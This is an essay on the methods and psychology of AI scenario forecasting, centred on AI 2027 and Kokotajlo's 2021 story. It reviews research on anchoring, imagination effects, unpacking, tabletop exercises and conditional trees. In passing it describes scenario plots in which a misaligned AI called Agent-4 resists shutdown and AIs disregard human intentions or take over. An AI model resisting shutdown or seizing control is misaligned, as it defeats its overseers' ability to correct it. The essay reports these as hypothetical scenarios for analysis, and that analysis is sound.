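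The product rule is not in dispute, so accusing a forecaster of the fallacy settles little until someone shows which probability is wrong. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied conditional estimates of between 16% and 95% and got 0.4%. They said that each estimate assumed success at the earlier steps, so a critic has to argue from facts about AI that the later estimates should be higher.

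In a similar dispute in 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument that AI will kill or disempower everyone into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. He wrote that he was not committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had explicitly conditioned on each stage. Harms replied that saying so is not enough, and accused him of all three errors Yudkowsky had listed. Harms also showed that the method can exaggerate danger. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, merely because 99% feels reasonable, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

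A critic who multiplies the chances of the steps in Kokotajlo's story will underestimate the chance of getting useful AI assistants, because they could arrive in several ways. Pointing out this fallacy is a good answer to that critic, but not to one who says that the story as written won't happen, because the story specifies the steps.

The warning about updating applies to the writer too. Kaufman admitted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and then think like someone who has seen them. Kokotajlo had to do this for each new year of his story. His entry for 2026 was supposed to reflect everything that four years of imagined events would have taught him, but he had only the experience of someone living in 2021.

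### When an early year goes wrong

One problem with conditioning remains despite the replies so far. Once an early entry turns out false, the later ones describe what would follow from events that didn't happen. Suppose each year has a 70% chance of turning out close enough to the story for the next entry to apply. The entry for 2026 depends on four earlier years, so it has a 0.7^4, or about 24%, chance of still applying.

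In a related criticism of *AI 2027*, Marcus wrote that every later event would be delayed if AI agents that were great at research did not arrive by the end of 2025. A reader can correct for a delay by changing the dates and keeping the order of events, but a story is harder to repair when something different happens instead.

In Kokotajlo's story, the AI assistants of 2026 use "the technology developed for Diplomacy". As he told Collier, he was "totally wrong" about the games, and developers instead trained AI agents on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He was still right that the agents would arrive, although he was wrong about how they would be trained. But other claims in the same entry, such as AI companions that learn new video games every month, followed from the training method he had imagined.

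The chip forecast has the same problem. In the story, new factories end the 2024 shortage. Collier pointed out that almost all of these factories were late in reality and that the shortage got worse. A reader who knew this at the start of 2025 could not use the 2026 entry to predict what would happen next, because it describes a surge in demand after the industry has caught up and doesn't cover what the same surge would do during a shortage.

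## How a vivid story can pull beliefs toward it

A reader can know that a detailed story is almost certainly false and still finish it believing more than the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied three effects that could cause this, and all three could affect the homeowner with the unfinished kitchen.

Suppose she sees another firm's poster promising a new kitchen in four weeks. Her own estimate may move towards four weeks, although the poster has nothing to do with her builder. This is *anchoring*, the pull of a number that people have just seen, whether or not it is relevant. If she spends an evening picturing damp behind the old units, damp may seem more likely to her the next morning, though she has learned nothing new about the wall. This is an *imagination effect*, or an *explanation effect* if she also works out how the damp could have got there.

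*Unpacking* an event into its possible causes can raise the total probability people give it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that her building work will be delayed. If a friend instead asks her for the chance of a delay caused mainly by damp, then by late deliveries, then by a sick builder, then by anything else, her answers may add up to 50%.

### Anchoring on a number or date

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

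A date in a forecast is evidence of what an informed person thinks, unlike a random number on a wheel. A reader who moves their estimate from 2050 to 2040 after seeing the title *AI 2027* may simply be learning from people who have studied the question. Anchoring is any part of the shift that goes beyond what this evidence justifies, and outside a laboratory it is hard to separate from learning.

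An anchor can also make a range too narrow. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) suggests that people who must give a single best estimate become more overconfident about the range around it. They may start from the estimate and not move far enough away. Someone who has just read a story in which AI overtakes people in 2027 might consider 2032 very late, even if she would have called it early a week before.

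### Imagining and explaining an event

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll also asked some students to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

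In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely than the others to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. The effect may therefore be stronger for a memorable event than for a number, though one experiment is weak evidence for this.

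The election experiment helps separate this effect from the benefit Kokotajlo claims for writing a story out. The two groups imagined incompatible results of the same election, so they can't both have discovered something true about it. The homeowner, by contrast, would have noticed the delay for her stone worktop in any careful schedule, whatever ending she imagined. If a forecaster becomes more confident in fast progress after writing a fast story, he could write an equally careful slow one and see whether that raises his confidence in slow progress. If it does, at least part of the increase came from the writing rather than from anything he learned.

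Psychologists disagree about why imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Carroll thought that people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed instead that people imagine or explain something by temporarily assuming it is true and then asking how well it fits the evidence they have. In this account, the assumption changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and look for information, in ways that favor it over the alternatives. Koehler concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

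The finding has held up better than any single explanation for it. In a more recent paper on what makes explanations believable, Tešić and Hahn still describe research as consistently showing that an explanation raises people's confidence in what it explains.

### Unpacking an outcome into its parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

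P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support usually grows when someone replaces a general description with a list of specific possibilities. Suppose a reader gives "AI takes over by 2035" a support of 1 and "AI does not take over by 2035" a support of 4. She judges the chance of a takeover to be 1/5, or 20%. If a friend describes takeover by hacking, by persuasion and by other means, support for a takeover might rise to 1.5, and her estimate to 1.5/5.5, or 27%. If the friend instead lists ways to avoid a takeover, such as a technical dead end, a treaty or good safety research, support for no takeover might rise from 4 to 6, and her estimate would fall to 1/7, or 14%.

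In one study, Tversky and Koehler asked about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Some participants put the chance of a natural cause at 58% on average. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause. These three categories cover the same deaths as "a natural cause", but their estimates add up to 73%. The gap was smaller when participants estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

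Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy because each part may look reasonable alone, and the error appears only when someone adds their probabilities. A single story unpacks an outcome only slightly, by describing one way it could happen. A collection with seven vignettes about different catastrophes and none about a decade of modest progress unpacks catastrophe much more.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a similar effect among political experts. He had them work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, the kind of exercise consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, *Mind Wide Open* on Bet On It, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards their probabilities for the Canadian outcomes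 added up to 158% on average.

An expert can bring the total back to 100% by dividing every figure by 1.58, so that 40% becomes about 25%. But if the exercise described the break-up of Canada more vividly than its survival, the break-up will still have too large a share.

The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock divided his experts into "foxes", who think flexibly and tentatively, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. But according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the scenarios worsened the foxes' scores and left the hedgehogs' unchanged, because the hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that did not fit their theories. Foxes who specialised in the country being forecast did worst.

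The total of 158% is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because it is wrong whatever happened to Canada. Quebec voted to stay in 1995 by just over one percentage point, and if it had voted to leave, experts who had raised their estimates might have looked right. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who uses stories to forecast AI, since many of the people who write and read these stories are specialists who take strange possibilities seriously.

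### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Other experiments support the consultants' claim. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested how scenarios affected the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. Business students made forecasts about issues they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident.

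Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Details make an unlikely future more believable than it should be, which helps people who had been too sure it would not happen. If he is right, the benefit depends on the reader's initial estimate. A vivid story may improve the estimate of someone who gives human-level AI within ten years a 1% chance, mostly because she has never thought about it, but it may worsen the estimate of someone who already gives it 60%.

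Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got a different result. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than one did. Unlike Schoemaker's, this study had a control group. Schoemaker measured confidence by the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured that width separately from stated confidence and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the width. People might therefore give a wider range and still feel more confident in it.

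Both studies used students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years. Each expert gave an opinion, then read one of three or four scenarios and spent a morning discussing it with others who had read the same one. In the afternoon, all the groups met to compare results. The experts gave their opinions again after each stage.

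After the morning session at an ocean port, experts had changed 71% of their opinions about investments, and the changes tended to follow the scenario each expert had been assigned. When an investment was useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed opinions had become more favourable, compared with 47% of changed opinions overall. When it was wasteful, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's scenario was no evidence about which future would come. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their opinions.

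Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an informed person reading *AI 2027*. It had no control group, so some opinions might have changed anyway, but that would not explain why they moved toward the scenario.

After the experts at the port saw all the scenarios in the afternoon, their average confidence was 81%, the same as before the workshop, though 69% of individual judgments had changed. Seeing the scenarios did affect recommendations in a separate workshop at a federal agency, where the share favoring the least flexible type of investment fell from 65% to 50%. Considering several scenarios may therefore help people choose plans that suit more than one future, even when it doesn't improve their probability estimates.

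Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Goodwin and colleagues asked 68 business students to forecast demand for phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. Some also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

| Information given | Average error of the forecast, in units |
|---|---|
| Graph only | 16.9 |
| Graph and two mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Graph and two extreme scenarios | 23.4 |

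The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand, such as the optimistic one after a rise, and ignored the other. However, the researchers had generated the demand figures from a formula, so neither scenario contained anything useful, and the experiment could only show how scenarios can distract people, not how they might inform them.

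The largest test was more favorable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues reported experiments from a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, they randomly assigned nearly 1,600 forecasters to receive about 45 minutes of scenario training, training in probability, or no training. Scenario training made forecasts more accurate than no training did, but probability training helped more.

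The gains from scenario training were small. Among people working alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. These scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those in the earlier examples, because the tournament counted both the event and its absence. Midway through the time a question was open, scenario training made no difference for people working alone. The researchers dropped it in the second year and kept the probability training.

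The scenario course taught people to think of more possible futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change or letting probabilities add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The experiment can't show whether the scenarios or the warnings helped. The questions also stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the result may not apply to stories that cover five years.

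### The risk to the writer

Kokotajlo's method requires the writer to assume that imagined events have happened, which Koehler says raises confidence in them. By the time he reaches 2026, he is assuming four imagined years. This is fine while he writes, because he is judging what would follow from those events. But when he later judges how likely the events of 2026 really are, he has to stop assuming the earlier years, and Koehler's review suggests that people do this badly.

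The numbers a writer makes up for one year of a story can also anchor the numbers for the next. Goodwin and colleagues describe earlier research in which people forecast a series that has no trend. Their forecasts behave like a weighted average of the series' mean and its latest value, even when the latest value is high or low by chance.

Suppose annual spending on some technology is usually about $100 million, and the writer puts $140 million in the 2023 entry without much reason. If he sets each later figure halfway between the previous year's and the usual $100 million, he will write $120 million for 2024 and $110 million for 2025, so the error shrinks. An error doesn't shrink this way in something that grows from year to year, such as the size of AI models. If he makes the 2023 model twice as large as it should be and then applies the correct growth rate, every later model will also be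 twice as large as it should be.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts show how hard it is to detect such effects in practice. Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* early in 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median forecast for AGI that January was 2038, about eleven years later than Kokotajlo's. It fell to 2035 by the middle of the year, 2032 in December and 2031 by the time the scenario came out, moving seven years closer to the story's 2027 setting over 15 months of work on it.

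Lifland attributes his change in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and the later ones to early results from the team's forecasting model and better test scores than he had expected. After the team corrected faults in the model, and for other reasons, he moved back to 2033 in July 2025. The story may also have moved his forecast towards its date, but nobody could tell how much from these figures.

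Kokotajlo's forecast moved the other way, from 2027 to 2028, near the end of the project. This is mild evidence that a story does not pull strongly on a forecaster's beliefs, at least when he keeps his probabilities separate from it.

In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the team did not also move the story's date. The team could adjust the figures for computing power without altering much else, but moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have meant rewriting a large part of the scenario. A forecaster can revise a probability in a minute, so when the story and the probability disagree, the story is more likely to be out of date.

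### How readers took the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was meant to affect what people believed. Lifland told Filan that events feel more pressing or real in a scenario than in an abstract argument. An Astral Codex Ten post published the same day as the scenario expressed hope that it would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Only the specific disagreement would test the forecast, since Carroll's students could get a feeling of plausibility for either candidate.

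Lifland said the name contributed to readers focusing on the date more than the team had expected. He thought many people had rightly concluded that AGI could come quickly, but some had fixed on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it was not the writers' median forecast.

The introduction had described the scenario as one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 was a mode and not a median. These statements did not prevent confusion. When the team released a new forecasting model at the end of the year, newspapers began to report that the team had changed its mind.

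In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a clarification that sorted the newspapers' errors into three kinds:

- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the team had been confident that some AI milestone would arrive in 2027.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with newer forecasts of a different kind.
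- The same four took the forecast on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's estimates.

A headline in *Inc* said an expert had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". Even in the scenario's darker ending, AI doesn't kill people until 2030. *Inc* seems to have confused the year in the scenario's title with the date of its most frightening event.

AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. The clarification itself confused one reader, who compared two rows of a table and asked how the team could expect AGI before AI that writes software better than people do. AI Futures Project replied that the AGI row gave a mode, the most likely year, while the row for the coding milestone gave a median.

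These are mistakes about what the team believed, and they don't show that readers were anchored, because a newspaper can misreport a forecast without changing any reader's own. To test whether the title anchored people, researchers could give similar readers the same scenario under different titles, such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2031*, and then ask for their own dates. No such study seems to exist. The experiments make some anchoring likely, but the press coverage doesn't show how large it was.

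### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the ways to counter this pull, explaining the opposite has the best direct support. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Craig Anderson. He showed people invented data on whether risk-taking firefighters are better at their jobs, asked some of them to explain the relationship, and then told them the data were fictional. Those who had written an explanation still believed in the relationship more strongly than those who had not. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, significantly reduced this bias but did not remove it. Describing both possible relationships before seeing any data worked equally well.

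Later work by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman suggested that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite, may be enough. Before starting *AI 2027*, a reader could apply both findings by spending ten minutes thinking about how AI progress might stall for a decade and how it might not.

*AI 2027* has a version of this remedy in its second ending. Lifland said the team worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. But both endings share the same history up to the branch, and superintelligence arrives at about the same time in each, so the second ending offers an alternative to catastrophe but not a different timeline. It may also be too unlikely to work well as a counterweight, since it requires people to get lucky several times. The team had tried for a while to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but could not make one seem realistic.

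A broader remedy is to collect many different vignettes, as AI Impacts did. The evidence for this is mixed: Schoemaker's students became less confident, the transport experts did not, and Tetlock's experts ended up with probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Support theory suggests that the choice of vignettes matters more than their number. Ten stories of rapid change would probably make rapid change seem likelier, so the collection would also need stories in which little happens, and few people want to write those.

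Litchfield and Fan found another possible drawback in experiments where people explained why staff at a burger chain were stealing. People who wrote several explanations were more willing to look for further information before acting, but having several good explanations could also make people feel they needed no more data.

Prizes for rival scenarios are an untested way to reduce bias. The *AI 2027* team planned to give thousands of dollars to the best alternatives, which would have come from people with different assumptions. Lifland told Filan that some people submitted scenarios, but they were less exciting than the team had hoped. Even a very good rival scenario helps only those who read it, and in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

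Printing probabilities beside the story has not been directly tested either. *AI 2027* has a panel of numerical forecasts next to the text, and the newspapers still misread its dates. One commenter suggested giving words such as "likely" fixed numerical meanings, as intelligence analysts sometimes do. This might help with vague wording, but the year 2027 was already specific. A median in the subtitle would have been harder to miss than one in a supplement.

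The tournament provides good evidence that training forecasters in probability helps, but most readers of a scenario won't do that training. A simpler precaution, taken from the design of the transport study, is for readers and writers to write down their own probabilities before they begin. This won't stop the story from changing their minds, but they can see how far they have moved and ask which fact or argument in the story justified the change.

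## Adding probabilities, models and exercises to the story

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story largely alone. *AI 2027* had five named authors, about 25 role-played exercises, more than a hundred reviewers and five research supplements. Other groups have attached forecasts to their stories or written several stories at once. Each addition addresses a weakness of the one-author method, but most also introduce a new one.

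### Writing the story twice

The *AI 2027* team wrote a draft by repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft, which Kokotajlo calls the "practice scenario", and started again.

Writing the story a second time can fix faults left by the first pass, because the writer already knows what the earlier years must lead to. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, says that models barely grew in 2024 but gives the models of 2025 trillions of parameters. His procedure didn't require him to go back and fix the inconsistency.

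Rewriting can also help when choosing the most likely next year doesn't produce the most likely story. The writer who left AI companies unregulated in 2024, because that had a 60% chance, has thought about 2025 by her second draft. She may now notice that the story with regulation was more probable overall. But if she again asks only what is most likely to happen next at each step, she will probably give the same answers and tell the same story more tidily.

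The team added the hopeful branch after the catastrophic ending, and it took several attempts. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, this branch was harder because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms considered the catastrophic ending the only realistic one and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. When a writer has trouble reaching an ending, that is weak evidence that the ending is unlikely, but readers of the finished story usually don't hear about the trouble.

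Other people have since written variants of *AI 2027*. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* changes two main assumptions, which it calls "independent variables". In the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, but in this variant Agent-4 fights back. The difference shows how much the hopeful branch relies on Agent-4 not resisting. That effect would be easier to isolate if the variant didn't also make alignment slightly easier and alter some smaller assumptions.

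### Tabletop exercises and reviewers

In a *tabletop exercise*, participants play the roles of companies, governments and AI systems as events unfold. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour version for 8 to 14 people, which the team has run more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, China has stolen a copy, and both are using it to speed up their research. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks that before then, governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way and companies are unlikely to have good enough security to keep China out. After that, governments will consider extreme moves.

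The exercise therefore begins roughly where extending trends stops helping much. A writer working alone decides what the US, China and the AI will do, so none of them can surprise him. In the exercise, the person playing China has a whole afternoon to look for a move the writer missed.

Most games end with superintelligence. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

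These results don't show how likely each outcome is. Every game starts with the same AI and the same theft, so even a thousand games wouldn't show how likely the world is to reach that position. The players aren't heads of government, and they have hours to make decisions that might take a real government months. One player in such a game thought afterwards that China could have been bolder and wanted to try again. If the result depends on who plays China, a tally of results partly reflects who was playing.

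A surprising move in an exercise can still help a writer, who can ask whether a real government would have the same reasons to make it. The team credits the exercises mostly in general terms, saying that they informed its thinking, so it is hard to tell how much of the plot they changed.

*AI 2027* had far more reviewers than the 2021 vignettes workshop, where participants reviewed each other's work. According to *AI 2027*, they included dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens of technical experts. Reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result. For example, the team thanks Gary Marcus, who later calculated that the darker ending was less likely than his being hit by an asteroid.

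AI Impacts had let writers stop revising once their critics no longer objected. AI Futures Project gave critics a reason to keep objecting after publication. It offered $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario. It also offered to bet with people who disagreed. These offers don't oblige the team to rewrite the published story.

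### Which models shaped *AI 2027*

The supplements to *AI 2027* look like the basis for its story, but readers disagreed about whether they were. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, compared the timelines model to a rough calculation that a writer includes in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Another view was that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense.

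Kokotajlo went through the history with Lifland to settle the question as well as they could from memory. He concluded that Habryka was closer to the truth but still understated the models' role. The team had spent months going back and forth between the story and the supplements, and each supplement had affected the story differently.

| Supplement | What it estimates | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|
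| Compute | The computing power available to AI companies | Put its results directly into the story, from the first version in early 2024 onwards |
| AI goals | What advanced AI systems will want | Chose the AI systems' goals largely on the basis of early versions |
| Security | How well companies can protect their AI | Confirmed that theft was likely, and used it for decisions about cyberattacks |
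| Takeoff | How fast AI improves once it speeds up AI research | Chose milestones and research speeds from it, but otherwise used it mostly as a check |
| Timelines | When AI reaches those milestones | Used a crude early version to help set the date, and later versions mostly as a check |

This difference affects what a mistake in a model means for the story. The story uses the compute figures, so any errors in them are also in the story. If the final timelines model is wrong, the story loses some support, but its date came from Kokotajlo's earlier median. He based that median on arguments about training AI to act as an agent and on a "very crude, handwavy" version of the later timelines model. The timelines model estimates when AI will master a set of test tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

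Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 implausible. But the team kept the story's date when his median forecast moved to 2028. As a check on the date, the model could therefore reveal a large error but not an error of one year.

Agreement between the story and the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people were revising both. If a model had produced a strange result, they could have changed the model, the story or their own opinions. The forecasting company FutureSearch provided separate forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue, which are a better test because its forecasters weren't writing the story.

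The takeoff models went back further, to the practice scenario, for which the team used a simplified version of a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could accelerate its own development. The team used later modelling to decide which milestones to include, such as an AI that outperforms the best human coders, and how much each should speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't remember how much this modelling had also changed the story's pace. They would have known if the team had kept a log of changes during the writing, which would have taken very little effort.

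### Forecasting after each stage of a story

In the scenario workshop that Lifland and others reported in March 2024, reviewers estimated probabilities as part of their reviews. They assumed that a colleague's five-stage scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then gave their median date for superintelligence, the chance that humanity would lose power, and the chance of a good future. A third session left time for discussion and revision.

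These questions can expose a conflict in the reviewer's views. Suppose her median is 2035, but she says it would be 2029 if the first two stages of a colleague's story came true. If she also thinks those stages are very likely, her median should already be well before 2035. Kokotajlo suspected that many readers of his 2021 story had this kind of conflict in their views.

To find the conflict, though, she also has to say how likely the two stages are. Her median is 2029 only if they happen, which is consistent with her earlier median of 2035 if she thinks they probably won't.

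*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* reports participants' opinions of the workshop but gives no figures for how much their forecasts changed. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents said the workshop was a good use of their time. Respondents generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it got people to do something they had already been meaning to do, and he suspected that a substantially better format existed. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously.

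One of the shared scenarios drew the kind of criticism the organisers wanted. Ajeya Cotra's notes included a figure for the computing power of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a month. A reader reconstructed it:

50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 utilisation × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The reader compared this with an outside estimate of how much computation Google had used to train its largest model, 7.7 × 10²⁵, and then asked whether companies were still using the number format on which the chip speed was based. Nobody could have asked that if the scenario had said only that companies "use a lot more computing power".

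Romeo Dean, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped run a modified version of the workshop for a student AI safety group. Participants spent two hours reading and discussing, then four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups. The organisers dropped the step in which people estimated the chances of superintelligence and doom given each other's scenarios, and thought the workshop was better without it. Instead, they asked participants to forecast seven AI test scores for 31 January 2025. They later decided that seven was too many for the time available and that about three would have been enough.

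Organisers' opinions and participants' surveys are weak evidence that people learn from scenario-writing exercises, because participants can enjoy the writing and learn little from it. Forecasts of test scores have an advantage over conditional forecasts, since everyone finds out within a year who was right. A forecast that depends on the first three stages of a colleague's scenario can't be scored if the second stage never happens.

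### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, started from a forecast and looked for events that would change it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The interviews and later work ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

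Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events that would change this probability a lot and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

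The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. Suppose she gives extinction a 10% chance, and an event with a 1% chance would raise this to 60%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to about 9.5%, because the two results, weighted by their chances, must average 10%. Learning the answer would therefore move her estimate by about 1 percentage point on average. Another event has a 40% chance, and would raise her estimate to 16% if it happened and lower it to 6% if it didn't. That answer would move her estimate by 4.8 points on average, so the second question is more useful. The researchers' own measure is more elaborate and expresses each question's value as a percentage of the greatest possible value, but it also gives higher scores to events that combine likelihood with influence on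 the forecast.

They compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. The highest-scoring new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum. The highest-scoring popular question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

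Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning that a difference this large would be unusual if the two kinds were equally informative). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, people often forecast a popular question because it matters in itself, and the websites weren't trying to find questions that predict extinction. The ratings also come from only eight people, who had to make quick judgements about very unlikely and distant events.

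The writer of a most-likely story includes an event because it will probably happen. If she was already 95% sure of it, seeing it happen can't change her view of the ending very much. The builder of a conditional tree looks for events that are uncertain and important, including some with a 10% chance that would never appear in the story. A tree therefore includes many of the shocks that the story leaves out. But a story, unlike a tree, describes what a company would do the month after a shock.

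Trees also take much more work. The researchers recommend shorter interviews, with only one or two questions from each, and suggest using language models to help. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to AI's abilities and alignment. All the experts were very concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or pessimism caused the difference.

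The researchers posted several of the highest-rated questions on two forecasting websites. They also propose a more important follow-up in 2030, when the first questions resolve, to check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Until then, the study shows only which answers superforecasters expect to find informative, and people may be poor judges of that.

### Writing several futures

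A set of scenarios lets writers follow more than one branch, but the number of branches grows very quickly. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives two examples. A study of European competition law used four factors with three possible values and one with six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. A study of risks from advanced AI had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. Its researchers surveyed experts about each factor, used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, and turned each cluster into a scenario.

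Considering one factor at a time would avoid the problem but miss how factors interact. For example, most people worried about AI would like more time before AGI arrives. But if alignment turned out to be easy, they might prefer AGI sooner, because they would get its benefits earlier at little risk.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The centre wrote them between August 2024 and April 2025 to help officials test policies. It names Kokotajlo's 2021 story as one of four influences, and says it helped the centre decide what to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations.

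The centre began with 25 factors and removed those that were mainly causes or effects of others. Nine yes-or-no questions remained, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. These have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. For example, it rejected every set in which America and China are in an escalating AI race but AI can't automate AI research. That removed 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

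A short rule can also exclude more than its writers intended. The centre rejected any future that combined three things: no international agreement, one developer a year ahead of everyone else, and an American lead over China of less than a year. If the leading developer were American, America would be at least a year ahead of China, so the last two conditions can't both hold. They can if the developer is Chinese, so the rule, read literally, excludes every world in which a Chinese company has pulled far ahead on its own. Someone writing a year-by-year story could overlook that possibility too, but wouldn't have ruled it out in advance.

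The centre also left out some futures that it found plausible. It dropped worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse was more relevant to officials. The ten endings, like the AI Impacts vignettes, are therefore not a random sample of possible futures.

After grouping what was left, the team drafted each scenario year by year. Several scenarios start the same way and then split at some event, so a reader can see which event makes the difference. Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts expected a long standoff. The published set includes both endings, whereas a single story could have included only one.

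The Centre for Future Generations added most of its numbers after writing the plots. It assumed that the computing power used for the largest training run would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in the slump scenario and 3.5-fold in the intelligence explosion, with slower growth later. *AI 2027* used compute figures from a model to write its story. The Centre instead chose figures for its graphs to fit the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but provide no independent support for any of them.

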